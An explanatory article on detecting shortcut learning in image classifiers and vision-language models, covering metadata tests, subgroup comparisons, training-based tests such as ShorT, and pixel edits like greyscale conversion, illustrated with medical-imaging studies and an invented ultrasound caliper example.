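# Testing Vision Models for Shortcuts by Editing the Image

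## Shortcuts, peripheral cues and what an edited image can test

Shortcut learning is a machine-learning model's tendency to learn a rule that gives right answers on the available data for a reason unrelated to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that score well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. The rule depends on a cue in the data, so it fails when that cue changes. With images, researchers can look for such a rule directly by changing only the pixels that carry the cue and checking whether the model's answer changes.

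Two kinds of vision model matter here. A classifier takes an image and picks a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each label. A vision-language model takes an image and some text, typically a question, and answers in words.

In a well-known case from 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals, but it did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals that were not in its training data. Technicians put a small metal token in the corner of each X-ray, and its position varied between hospitals. The classifier had learned to recognise the hospital from marks like this one, and because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the hospital predicted the diagnosis fairly well.

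Ordinary testing rarely exposes shortcuts because developers usually hold back part of a shuffled image collection as the test set, so the test images share the quirks of the training images. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy collection in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules tell the shapes apart: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. Scores on held-out pictures from the same collection can't distinguish between these rules. A plain three-layer network learned position. It did very well on the held-out pictures but fell to random guessing on pictures where position no longer matched shape.

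### Who decides which cues are peripheral

A core cue is image content that should decide the answer, such as the lesion in a photograph of a mole. A peripheral cue is content that may correlate with the answer but should not decide it. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) studies a clear example in a public archive of skin photographs, where coloured calibration patches lie beside the lesion in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) reports pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled everyday photographs, where a watermark influenced the classifier more than the object did.

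People have to judge which cues are peripheral, because the pixels alone don't show it. For everyday objects, a vote among laypeople may be good enough. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear alongside the object without being part of it, like the fingers in photographs of sticking plasters. They showed crowd workers the five image features that mattered most to a classifier for each of 232 object classes. Five workers judged each feature, and the majority placed 160 of the 1,160 features outside the object. A follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), extended the vote to all 1,000 classes and found 630 of 5,000 features spurious, including all five features in 15 of the classes.

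Singla and Feizi warn that this procedure may miss signals with no specific location in the image. A tint over the whole image seems to be one such signal. Medical scans also require a clinician, because crowd workers cannot tell which marks are signs of disease.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that apply this criterion. Researchers instead object to a correlation on one of four grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not hold on new data, a person would not use it, or using it does harm. All four apply to the metal token, but other correlations may be objectionable on some grounds and not others. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the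 other, but Bell and Wang note that a model could predict the tides from the brightness fairly well. In medicine, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, the aim may be to do better than people, so if a cue holds everywhere, the fact that no doctor would use it is a weak objection.

An edited image can show that a model's answer depends on a cue, but not that the answer shouldn't depend on it. A tester should therefore name the peripheral cue, and explain why it counts as peripheral, before running any tests.

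Whether a cue is core or peripheral also depends on the task. Colour is a core cue when clinicians examine moles with a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that brings out colours and structures under the surface of the skin. As *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes, these findings help them decide whether to reassure, monitor, biopsy or treat, and blue-grey areas are among the structures they look for. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* lists change of colour among the items on a standard diagnostic checklist. Colour is peripheral if the task is to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. It can even be both within one photograph, since a blue-grey area inside the mole is evidence but a blue line drawn next to it is not. *DermArtifactDB*, a catalogue of seven kinds of artefact in skin images, includes such ink marks, typically blue or black, which clinicians leave during an examination.

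Some properties are hard to classify as shortcuts or legitimate cues, even when the task is fixed. A patient's age affects both the appearance of a chest X-ray and the risk of disease, so some use of age by a model may be appropriate. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts an effect of age as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without improving its performance much. Rulers, watermarks and measurement marks are usually easier to classify, which is one reason they make good first targets for a test.

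### Four measures and an invented example

Accuracy is the share of all images that the model classifies correctly. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that it labels diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy images that it labels healthy. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

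The four measures can move very differently. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a commercially approved classifier on photographs of the same 130 lesions with and without violet surgical ink. Without ink, the classifier flagged 22 of the 23 melanomas and cleared 90 of the 107 benign moles, for a sensitivity of 95.7% and a specificity of 84.1%. With ink, it flagged all 23 melanomas but cleared only 49 of the benign moles, so specificity fell to 45.8% and accuracy fell from 86% to 55%. AUC alone would not have revealed most of this damage. It fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, probably because the ink raised the scores of benign and malignant lesions alike and left their order largely intact.

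An invented example will be useful from here on. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 ultrasound images, 500 of diseased patients and 500 of healthy ones. Some carry calipers, the coloured marks that an operator places on the screen to measure a structure. Operators tend to measure what looks suspicious, so the calipers are unevenly spread:

| | Calipers | No calipers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 400 | 100 | 500 |
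| Healthy | 100 | 400 | 500 |

A rule that uses only the calipers answers "diseased" if they are present and "healthy" if they are not. It is right on 400 diseased images and 400 healthy ones, or 800 out of 1,000, so its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are all 80%. Its AUC is 0.80. A classifier that assessed the tissue and erred on one image in five in each group would have the same accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

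### Predicting, encoding and depending

Three questions about the calipers are easy to confuse: whether they predict the label in this collection, whether the model's internal features encode them, and whether the model's answer depends on them.

We can measure how well a cue predicts the label by counting how often the two match. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses the match probability p = P(t = y), the chance that the label a cue suggests (t) is the true label (y). For the calipers, p is 0.8. A high p makes a shortcut available, but it doesn't show that a model uses it. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which studies robots that follow verbal instructions, formally defines this distinction. The training data link an irrelevant visual cue Z to the task T, so the mutual information I(T; Z) is above zero, but the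 robot takes a shortcut only if its learned policy acts on Z where it should act on T.

To find out whether a model encodes a cue, researchers usually train a probe, a small additional model that predicts the cue from the main model's internal activations. Brown and colleagues tested for patients' ages in a classifier trained to detect fluid around the lungs. They froze its feature-extracting layers and trained a new output to predict age from them. The predictions were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age every time and 6.4 years for a model trained to predict age. So the classifier encoded some information about age, even though it hadn't been trained to predict it.

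Recovering age with a probe doesn't show that the classifier uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a model's later layers may never use a property that a probe can recover. The probe may also have detected something merely correlated with the property. Brown and colleagues trained some models on data in which age and disease were strongly linked and others on data in which they were not, then compared models from both groups that encoded age about equally well. Performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of patients' age in the models trained on the linked data, and by 1.6% in the others.

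Language researchers had met the same problem earlier. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises, Elazar and colleagues (2021) deleted a property from a model's internal representation and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They found that how well a probe could detect the property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

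A model depends on a cue if changing only that cue would change its answer. Ordinary image collections don't contain pairs of images that differ only in the cue. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, show how testing without such pairs can mislead. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars (label 0) from vertical bars (label 1). In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Given enough data, the network still learned to classify by orientation, and its predictions stayed the same when the experimenters flipped a bar's colour. Yet TCAV, an interpretability method that relies on correlations, gave colour an importance score of 1.0.

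A little arithmetic shows the trap. Say the two classes are equally large and the network is perfect, so that it outputs 0 for every horizontal bar and 1 for every vertical one. Its average output is then 0.1 on red bars and 0.9 on green bars. That is a gap of 0.8 between the colours for a network that makes no use of colour, and it arises because sorting the bars by colour has also sorted them by orientation. Setting the colour by hand breaks the link. Goyal and colleagues define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

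$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

where I is the image and "do" means that somebody sets C to that value, as opposed to picking out images that happen to have it. For the coloured bars the effect is zero.

Comparing the model's errors on unedited images with and without the cue is still somewhat informative, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Nauta and colleagues suspect, for instance, that the coloured patches in the skin archive appear mostly beside lesions that are easy to recognise as benign.

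Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal states instead of the pixels. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) overwrote the internal states of vision-language models at the positions where a probe had done well, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from overwriting random positions. This method requires access to the model's internals, whereas anyone who can submit an image and read the answer can test a pixel edit.

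### Removing, replacing and adding a cue

Comparing two cases that differ in only one feature is a method older than computer vision. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, explains it with a hiring study in which science faculty received identical résumés under the name John or Jennifer, and favoured John. Only the name differed, so it must account for the gap. In an image test, the original and the edited copy correspond to the two résumés. A fixed classifier receives the cue only through the image, so any change in its output must come from the pixels that changed. Those pixels may include more than the cue, such as a smudge where a ruler used to be, and much of the work in designing a test is ruling that out.

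An edit can remove the cue, replace it with another version, or add it to images that lack it. Changing a bar from red to green is a replacement. Nauta and colleagues tested removal and addition on the same skin classifier. First they removed the coloured patches from benign images by inpainting, which fills the gap with generated skin. Specificity on those images fell from 0.999 to 0.788, as 21.1% of them switched from benign to malignant. Then they pasted patches into malignant images. Sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191, as 69.5% of those images switched from malignant to benign.

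The removal test gave 21.1% and the insertion test 69.5%, although the model and the cue were the same. A benign lesion still looks benign without its patch, and the remaining evidence was usually enough. In a malignant lesion with a patch, the two kinds of evidence conflict, and the patch usually determined the prediction. With the removal test alone, the researchers would have reported a moderate problem and missed that the shortcut could leave a patient's cancer undiagnosed.

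The same edits can test vision-language models. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) adds a visual cue endorsing one of the answer options, but leaves the question, the options, the correct answer and the evidence in the picture unchanged. A model that switches to a wrongly endorsed option has therefore followed the cue.

Editing the core cue may change the correct answer. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) cautions about this when the edit removes the target object or a defining part of it. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) change the answer deliberately. They erase an object from a photograph, leave in place the things that usually accompany it, and ask the model whether the object is there. The correct answer is now "no", but the surroundings suggest "yes". A tester therefore has to settle the correct answer for the edited image as well as for the original. This is easy with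 the calipers, provided the edit leaves the tissue alone, because erasing the marks from a scan doesn't change whether the patient has the disease.

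## Tests based on metadata and what they leave undecided

Many tests for shortcuts leave the image unchanged and use its metadata, meaning recorded facts such as the scanner, the hospital, the patient's age and sex, or the presence of a ruler. These tests can show that a collection of images contains a shortcut, and some give good reason to suspect that a model uses it. They are less effective at showing that the model's answer depends on one particular cue.

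### Predicting the label without the image

The easiest test to run is to train a small classifier on the metadata alone and score it on held-out cases, which doesn't require the vision model. If the classifier does much better than chance, a vision model that can infer the same metadata from the pixels has a shortcut available.

When the metadata is a single yes-or-no fact, you can calculate by hand how well it predicts the label. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, the study behind the metal-token case, pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 14,515 of 42,396 X-rays showed pneumonia, while at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) only 1,353 of 112,120 did. A rule that labels every Mount Sinai image diseased and every NIH image healthy correctly identifies 14,515 of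 the 15,868 pneumonia cases, a sensitivity of 91.5%, and 110,767 of the 138,648 other images, a specificity of 79.9%. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, here 0.857. On their held-out images, Zech and colleagues got 0.861 by sorting the X-rays by hospital. Their network, which used the X-rays themselves, scored 0.931 on the same mixture of hospitals but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system in Indiana.

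The same kind of test can use many facts at once. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) audited the brain scans behind much of the published work on tumour classifiers. The most popular collection merges several sources, and its tumour-free images come from a different source than its tumour images. The researchers gave a small tree-based classifier only file properties, such as pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings. On the official test images, it distinguished images with tumours from those without at a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.959. ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 0.967, and the best of nine networks scored 0.989. The file check takes minutes and needs no graphics processor.

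This doesn't tell us what the networks learned. All nine received images resized to a common grid, so none had access to file sizes or compression settings. They may have recognised tumours or the look of scans from a particular source. Vangala and colleagues point out that a score in the high nineties is consistent with either.

The comparison collection, of children's chest X-rays, shows that the test can also overstate the problem. When the file classifier was trained and scored within the official training images, it reached 0.992, but on the official test images it fell to 0.496, which is chance. The pattern in the files didn't carry over from training to test, so it can't have inflated any model's test score. A tester should therefore use the same split for the metadata classifier as for the vision model.

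*Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) proposes that if metadata with no diagnostic information predict the label with an AUC above 0.60, researchers should investigate before training any model. The paper applies this rule to six public mammography collections. In one, from King Abdulaziz University, no image size occurs in both classes, and a classifier given only the width, height, megapixels and aspect ratio reached an AUC of 0.979 on the public copy.

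Another of the six, the Chinese Mammography Database, passed this check with exactly 0.5 because all its images are the same size. But it has two parts, one of which is 98.4% malignant, and knowing only which part an image belongs to predicts malignancy with an AUC of 0.775. After dropping that part, Toufah and colleagues found that a patient's serial number predicted the diagnosis with an AUC of 0.993, because patients with the same diagnosis are listed in long runs. This may be harmless for a vision model, which isn't given serial numbers. It would matter if something visible in the images, such as a change of equipment, followed the numbering, but the researchers didn't test for that.

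The tester also has to choose the metadata fields carefully. *Reliability- and Anatomy-Consistency-Aware Multimodal Learning for Robust Fracture Classification from Bangladeshi Radiographs* (2026) leaves out the radiologist's main observation, which describes what the radiologist saw in the image and so reveals much of the answer. Of the remaining fields, bone type alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.45 on a four-way task where chance is 0.25, and the patient's sex gave 0.25. The bone-type score doesn't show whether a model should use that information, which is a question for clinicians.

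### Matching the test cases

A tester can also choose test images so that the metadata no longer predict the label. If the vision model's performance falls sharply on these images, the model probably relied on something correlated with the metadata.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, did this with hip X-rays. Facts about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. A network that saw only the X-rays managed 0.78, and adding its image features to the procedural facts brought no improvement. The researchers then kept all 207 fractures in the test set and picked about as many images without fractures in four different ways:

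| How they picked the images without fractures | AUC of the image network |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all patient facts, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient facts and hospital procedures | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from chance. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that these facts were the main source of the network's predictions.

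Matching tests more directly than a metadata classifier whether the vision model depends on a shortcut, because it involves the vision model itself. But it also replaces the easy comparison cases with ones that may be harder. The hip of an elderly patient who has fallen and needs an urgent scan may be harder to assess than the average hip, whether or not it is fractured, so some of the drop in performance could come from harder images. I doubt that this explains a drop all the way to chance.

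The researchers also tried the test on a second hip-fracture model, by Gale and colleagues, which scored 0.99 both before and after matching. They had fewer facts to match on for this model, but the result shows that a good model can still score well on matched cases.

### Comparing recorded subgroups

In a subgroup test, the tester splits the test images by a recorded cue and compares the model's performance across the groups. This requires running the trained model once and having labels for the cue.

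The standard example involves pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, then labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure mostly reflects patients doctors had already treated, but an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

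Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, found the same pattern with a network trained on CheXpert, another large collection of chest X-rays. The AUC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. On the NIH images, which the network hadn't trained on, it was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without.

The result of such a comparison depends heavily on which healthy images it includes. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues compared 300 images without pneumothorax, none of which had a drain, first with 300 pneumothorax cases that had drains and then with 300 that didn't. A model that only detected drains would score 1.0 in the first comparison and 0.5 in the second, so this design can detect the shortcut. If every image in the first comparison had a drain, diseased or not, the same model would score 0.5 in both, and the test would miss the shortcut.

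Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested a medical vision-language model and found an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. These similar scores are less reassuring than they look, because the drain group includes 10,494 images without pneumothorax, so drains can do little to separate the classes within it. The drain labels for images without pneumothorax are also doubtful. Another network supplied them, and when the researchers inspected a handful of images by eye, they found three labelled "no drain" that plainly had one.

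Even with good labels and a sensitive design, a gap between subgroups has more than one possible cause. Doctors tend to insert drains when the collapse is large or the patient is struggling, so cases with drains may be easier to recognise. But a drain that has worked may leave little collapse to see. In *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024), the network gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains even among patients without a pneumothorax, who had no large collapse to make the case easy. This makes it more likely that the network uses the drain as a shortcut, although these patients may have other visible signs of recent illness.

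The same study shows that the recorded attribute may not be the one that causes a difference in performance. Earlier work had found an unexplained difference between men and women in how well networks detected pneumothorax. In CheXpert, among patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. When Olesen and colleagues chose test images so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in detection was no longer significant. They note that differences in other illnesses could instead explain it. A tester who had recorded only sex would have found the fairness problem but could not have checked whether drains explained it.

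Getting the labels is often most of the work. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students mark the drains in CheXpert by hand. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a drain detector on some existing labels and discarded the images with uncertain predictions. The detector reached an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) conclude that labelling by hand is often infeasible, and that an automatic method they tried worked poorly when one subgroup was very small.

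Subgroup tests also miss any cue that nobody thought to record, a limitation that *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) emphasises. One alternative is to have an algorithm group images that the model represents similarly, then inspect the groups where the model performs worst. Olesen and colleagues did this for atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, and noticed heart monitor cables, which nobody had listed beforehand as a possible shortcut. Among images without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the sample from the worst group and 10% of the sample from the best.

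### Two explanations for the same caliper counts

The invented hospital from earlier makes the ambiguity exact. Of its 1,000 ultrasound images, 400 diseased and 100 healthy ones carry calipers. Suppose that a model gets these numbers right:

| | Calipers | No calipers |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 380 of 400 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Healthy | 60 of 100 (60%) | 380 of 400 (95%) |

The model's accuracy is 88%. Its sensitivity is 95% on images with calipers and 60% on images without them. It wrongly flags 40% of healthy images with calipers, but only 5% of those without. The model appears to use calipers as a sign of disease.

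A shortcut would produce these counts. Suppose the tissue is equally hard to judge in all four groups. In each group, 60% of images have tissue clear enough for the model to get them right whether or not calipers are present, and 5% have tissue so misleading that it gets them wrong either way. For the remaining 35%, the model predicts disease if calipers are present and no disease if they are absent. It then gets 60% + 35% = 95% of diseased images right with calipers and 60% without. For healthy images, it gets 60% right with calipers and 95% without.

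But a model that ignores calipers could produce them too. Suppose that the tissue looks suspicious in 95% of the diseased images with calipers, 60% of the diseased images without, 40% of the healthy images with calipers and 5% of the healthy images without. A model that labels an image diseased whenever the tissue looks suspicious would then produce exactly the counts in the table. The operators would have behaved quite normally, measuring 420 of the 500 suspicious-looking images and 80 of the other 500.

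These models produce the same four counts, so no calculation on those counts can tell them apart. Collecting more images of the same kind wouldn't help. Erasing the calipers from the 500 images that have them would distinguish the models, as long as the edit changes nothing else. The shortcut model would change its answer on 175 of those images, and the tissue-only model on none.

Matching the subgroups more closely can help distinguish between the explanations. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that differences between demographic groups may reflect the mix of cases, so it samples the same combinations of findings and labels for every group. The hospital could do something similar if it had recorded how conspicuous each abnormality was, but it would still be relying on that record to capture everything that makes an image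 easy or hard.

### Varying how much a model encodes

A patient's age affects the whole image, so it can't be erased. For such attributes, Brown and colleagues developed ShorT (shortcut testing), which changes how the model is trained and leaves the images as they are.

The researchers train a network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for age, that share the same internal features. During training, they multiply the gradient from the age output before it reaches those features. A positive multiplier pushes the features to encode more about age, and a negative one pushes them to encode less. With 25 multipliers and five repeats of each, a single test requires 125 trained models. For each model, they measure how well a probe can recover age from the features and how unevenly the model performs across ages. If the models that encode more about age are also less fair, the encoding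 probably causes the unfairness.

The table gives the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness in five tests. A positive number means models that encoded more tended to be less fair.

| Task and attribute | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age, original data | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid around the lungs, age, link to disease strengthened | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs, age, link to disease removed | −0.12 | 0.22 |
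| Enlarged heart, race | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne, age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The three tests on lung fluid check the method. To strengthen the link between age and fluid, the researchers dropped older patients without fluid and younger patients with it, until the average ages of patients with and without fluid differed by 11.2 years. The correlation rose, as it should, and disappeared when they balanced the ages.

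Acne patients in the data were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. These are the usual signs of a shortcut, but making the model encode more or less about age had no significant effect on its fairness, and Brown and colleagues conclude that the differences in performance have another cause. The correlation between age encoding and fairness was 0.18, far below the 0.67 of a strong shortcut but close to the 0.22 that they count as a shortcut in the original lung data. "Weak or absent" therefore seems a fairer summary than "absent".

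ShorT requires the training data and a lot of computing, so a hospital can't run it on a classifier it has bought. It also tests what a training procedure tends to produce, so it doesn't show how a particular trained model treats a particular image.

Analysing a finished model's features takes far less work, but it mostly shows what the model encodes. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 tests in one software package. Three of them reported a shortcut every time on artificial features that contained none. Three to five of the other ten tests in the comparison flagged patients' sex in features from CheXpert, depending on the network.

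### Metadata as text

With a vision-language model, the tester can also put metadata into the prompt. The tester submits the same scan with a note that calipers are present and again with a note that they are absent, repeats each version enough times to allow for random variation, and compares the answers. The tester can swap file names in the same way. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of shortcuts in medical questions with images, lists file names and alternative text among the clues that can give away an answer, and recommends removing them.

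Any consistent change in the answers must come from the text, so this is a valid test of whether the model depends on the text, but not of whether it depends on the image. The calipers are still on the scan when the note is edited to state that there are none, and a model might ignore the note and use the marks. Changing the metadata has no effect on a classifier that receives only pixels.

### Metadata leave traces in the pixels

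Deleting a metadata field doesn't remove the corresponding information from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Badgeley and colleagues could identify the scanner from a hip X-ray with an AUC that rounds to 1.00. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) reports that networks could also predict the scanner, the pixel spacing and the hospital from fetal ultrasound images.

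Everyday photographs carry such traces as well. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (ICCV 2025), Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues studied 47 encoders, the part of a vision model that turns an image into a list of numbers. Some were trained on labelled images, some on images alone, and some on images with captions. The researchers compressed each ImageNet photograph at one of six JPEG levels, chosen at random, and trained a simple classifier to recover the level from the encoder's output. They did the same for three levels of sharpening and three of resizing. With the best encoders trained on captioned images, the classifiers were more than 80% accurate on all three tasks, although people often can't see the differences.

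Cameras are harder to test, because people photograph different things with different cameras. The team collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their camera records. They covered the central 90% of each image, which left the encoders almost unable to recognise the subject. Most encoders trained on captions still gave enough information to tell smartphones from other cameras more than 70% of the time, where chance is 50%.

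To see whether the encoded traces also affect results, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject in a pool of images. Some encoders were nearly perfect when the rest of the pool came from a different type of camera than the query. When the rest came from the same type as the query, the score could fall below 85%, because the encoder ranked a different scene from that type of camera above the same scene from the other type. Nobody can cleanly edit a photograph to look as if another camera had taken it, so photographing the scene twice is probably the best alternative.

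*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found the origin of these traces in the training data, where different subjects tend to come with different camera settings and compression. For example, in a huge collection of captioned web images, pictures about football have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers measured such links with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Between compression and subject, V was 0.047 in standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

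The researchers therefore created the link themselves by assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings. They varied the share of images that received their class's setting and gave the rest a random one. With no link, a classifier could hardly recover the compression setting from the trained network's features. As the link grew stronger, the classifier recovered the setting more accurately, and the network recognised fewer objects in ordinary test images. On test images with the same artificial link, the network's accuracy rose. The network also encoded more about resizing and the make of camera, which the researchers hadn't linked to anything.

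They repeated this with camera settings, using three sets of 6.4 million captioned images in which Cramér's V was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. Camera type consistently disrupted results most in the encoders trained on the set with the strongest link. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that models learn to use these traces as shortcuts, because the researchers controlled the strength of the link and the models' sensitivity changed with it.

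Image size can reveal the class of a mammogram in the King Abdulaziz University dataset, so Toufah and colleagues reduced all the images to 224 by 224 pixels. Four simple measures of texture and contrast still predicted the class with an AUC of 0.847. The researchers suspect that the two classes were processed differently before publication, which resizing can't undo.

### Choosing between the tests

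Unlike pixel edits, metadata tests use unaltered images, so there are no smudges or odd-looking patches to distort the results. They can also test for age, hospital and other attributes that affect the whole image. Most take little computation, though ShorT is an exception, and a metadata classifier can be used to detect a potential problem before anyone has trained a vision model. Metadata tests also show how common a cue is, which an edit can't. A ruler may change a model's output sharply, but if only one image in ten thousand contains a ruler, this will hardly affect the model's accuracy.

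For a visible, removable cue such as the caliper marks, it makes sense to check the metadata first, to see how common the marks are and how strongly they correlate with the diagnosis, and then to edit the images. The table shows what each test can establish.

| Test | Does the cue predict the label? | Does the model encode the cue? | Does the answer depend on the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the label from metadata alone | Yes | No | No |
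| Predict the cue from the model's features | No | Yes | No |
| Compare recorded subgroups | Only through the counts in each group | No | Suggestive, but cases may differ in difficulty |
| Match test cases on metadata | No | No | Stronger evidence, but for a bundle of facts |
| ShorT | No | Yes | For a training procedure, through its effect on fairness |
| Change metadata in the prompt | No | No | Yes, for the text only |
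| Edit the pixels that carry the cue | No | No | Yes, if the edit changes nothing else that matters |

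## Removing colour

Removing colour is the easiest pixel edit because it needs no mask and no generated content. It suits suspected cues such as a tint, a coloured border or a coloured patch beside a mole. The result is harder to interpret because a colour cue can survive the edit, and colour is often evidence that the model should use.

A digital image usually stores three numbers for each pixel, for red (R), green (G) and blue (B), each from 0 to 255. The standard conversion to grey replaces them with a single brightness value:

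$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

The weights reflect the eye's sensitivity to each colour, which is greatest for green. Most vision models expect three channels, so the tester copies the grey value Y into all three. *Seeing Time* (Zhou, Qing and colleagues, 2026) does this with OpenCV, a common image-processing library. OpenCV stores the channels in the order blue, green, red, so a tester who combines it with software that uses the opposite order can easily give red the weight meant for blue.

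The grey copy should have the same size and file format as the original. JPEG compresses colour more heavily than brightness, as *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes, and some models detect traces of compression, so it's safest to re-save the colour originals with the same settings or use a lossless format for both.

### When a colour cue survives as brightness

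The conversion merges two colours only if they have the same Y:

| Colour | R, G, B | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 255, 0, 0 | 76 |
| Dark green | 0, 130, 0 | 76 |
| Yellow | 255, 255, 0 | 226 |
| Blue | 0, 0, 255 | 29 |

In a hypothetical collection, half the images are diseased and have a red border, and the other half are healthy and have a dark green border. A classifier learns to answer "diseased" whenever the border's red channel is above 128, which gives it 100% accuracy. Converting the images to grey gives both borders the value 76, so the classifier calls every image healthy. Its accuracy falls to 50%, which reveals the shortcut.

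If the borders are yellow and blue instead, the same rule is right every time, both in colour and in grey, where the borders become 226 and 29. A tester would see no drop in accuracy and conclude that the classifier doesn't use the border, when it uses nothing else. A classifier that checked whether the border had more red than blue would fail on the same grey images, because their channels are all equal. So whether the test catches the shortcut depends on how the model reads the colour.

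*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* distinguishes degrading an image from breaking the link between cue and label. Greying the yellow and blue borders degrades the image but doesn't break that link. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts* found something similar with less artificial cues, where removing broad, smooth patterns from the brightness channel alone, or from the colour channels alone, did not fully eliminate the shortcuts.

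The tester can calculate Y for each colour if the cue's colours are known. If the cue's colour varies, the tester can recolour it in several ways, convert all the copies to grey, and train a small classifier to predict the colour each copy had before conversion. If the classifier does much better than always guessing the most common colour, the cue is still present as differences in brightness.

In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) show why the recolouring matters. They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object that have a typical colour, such as bananas, and trained probes to predict that colour from the output of vision encoders. They then tested the probes on kinds of object the probes had not been trained on. With a mid-sized version of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, the best probe was 77.0% accurate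 on colour images and 48.6% accurate on grey ones. Always guessing the most common colour would be 14% accurate.

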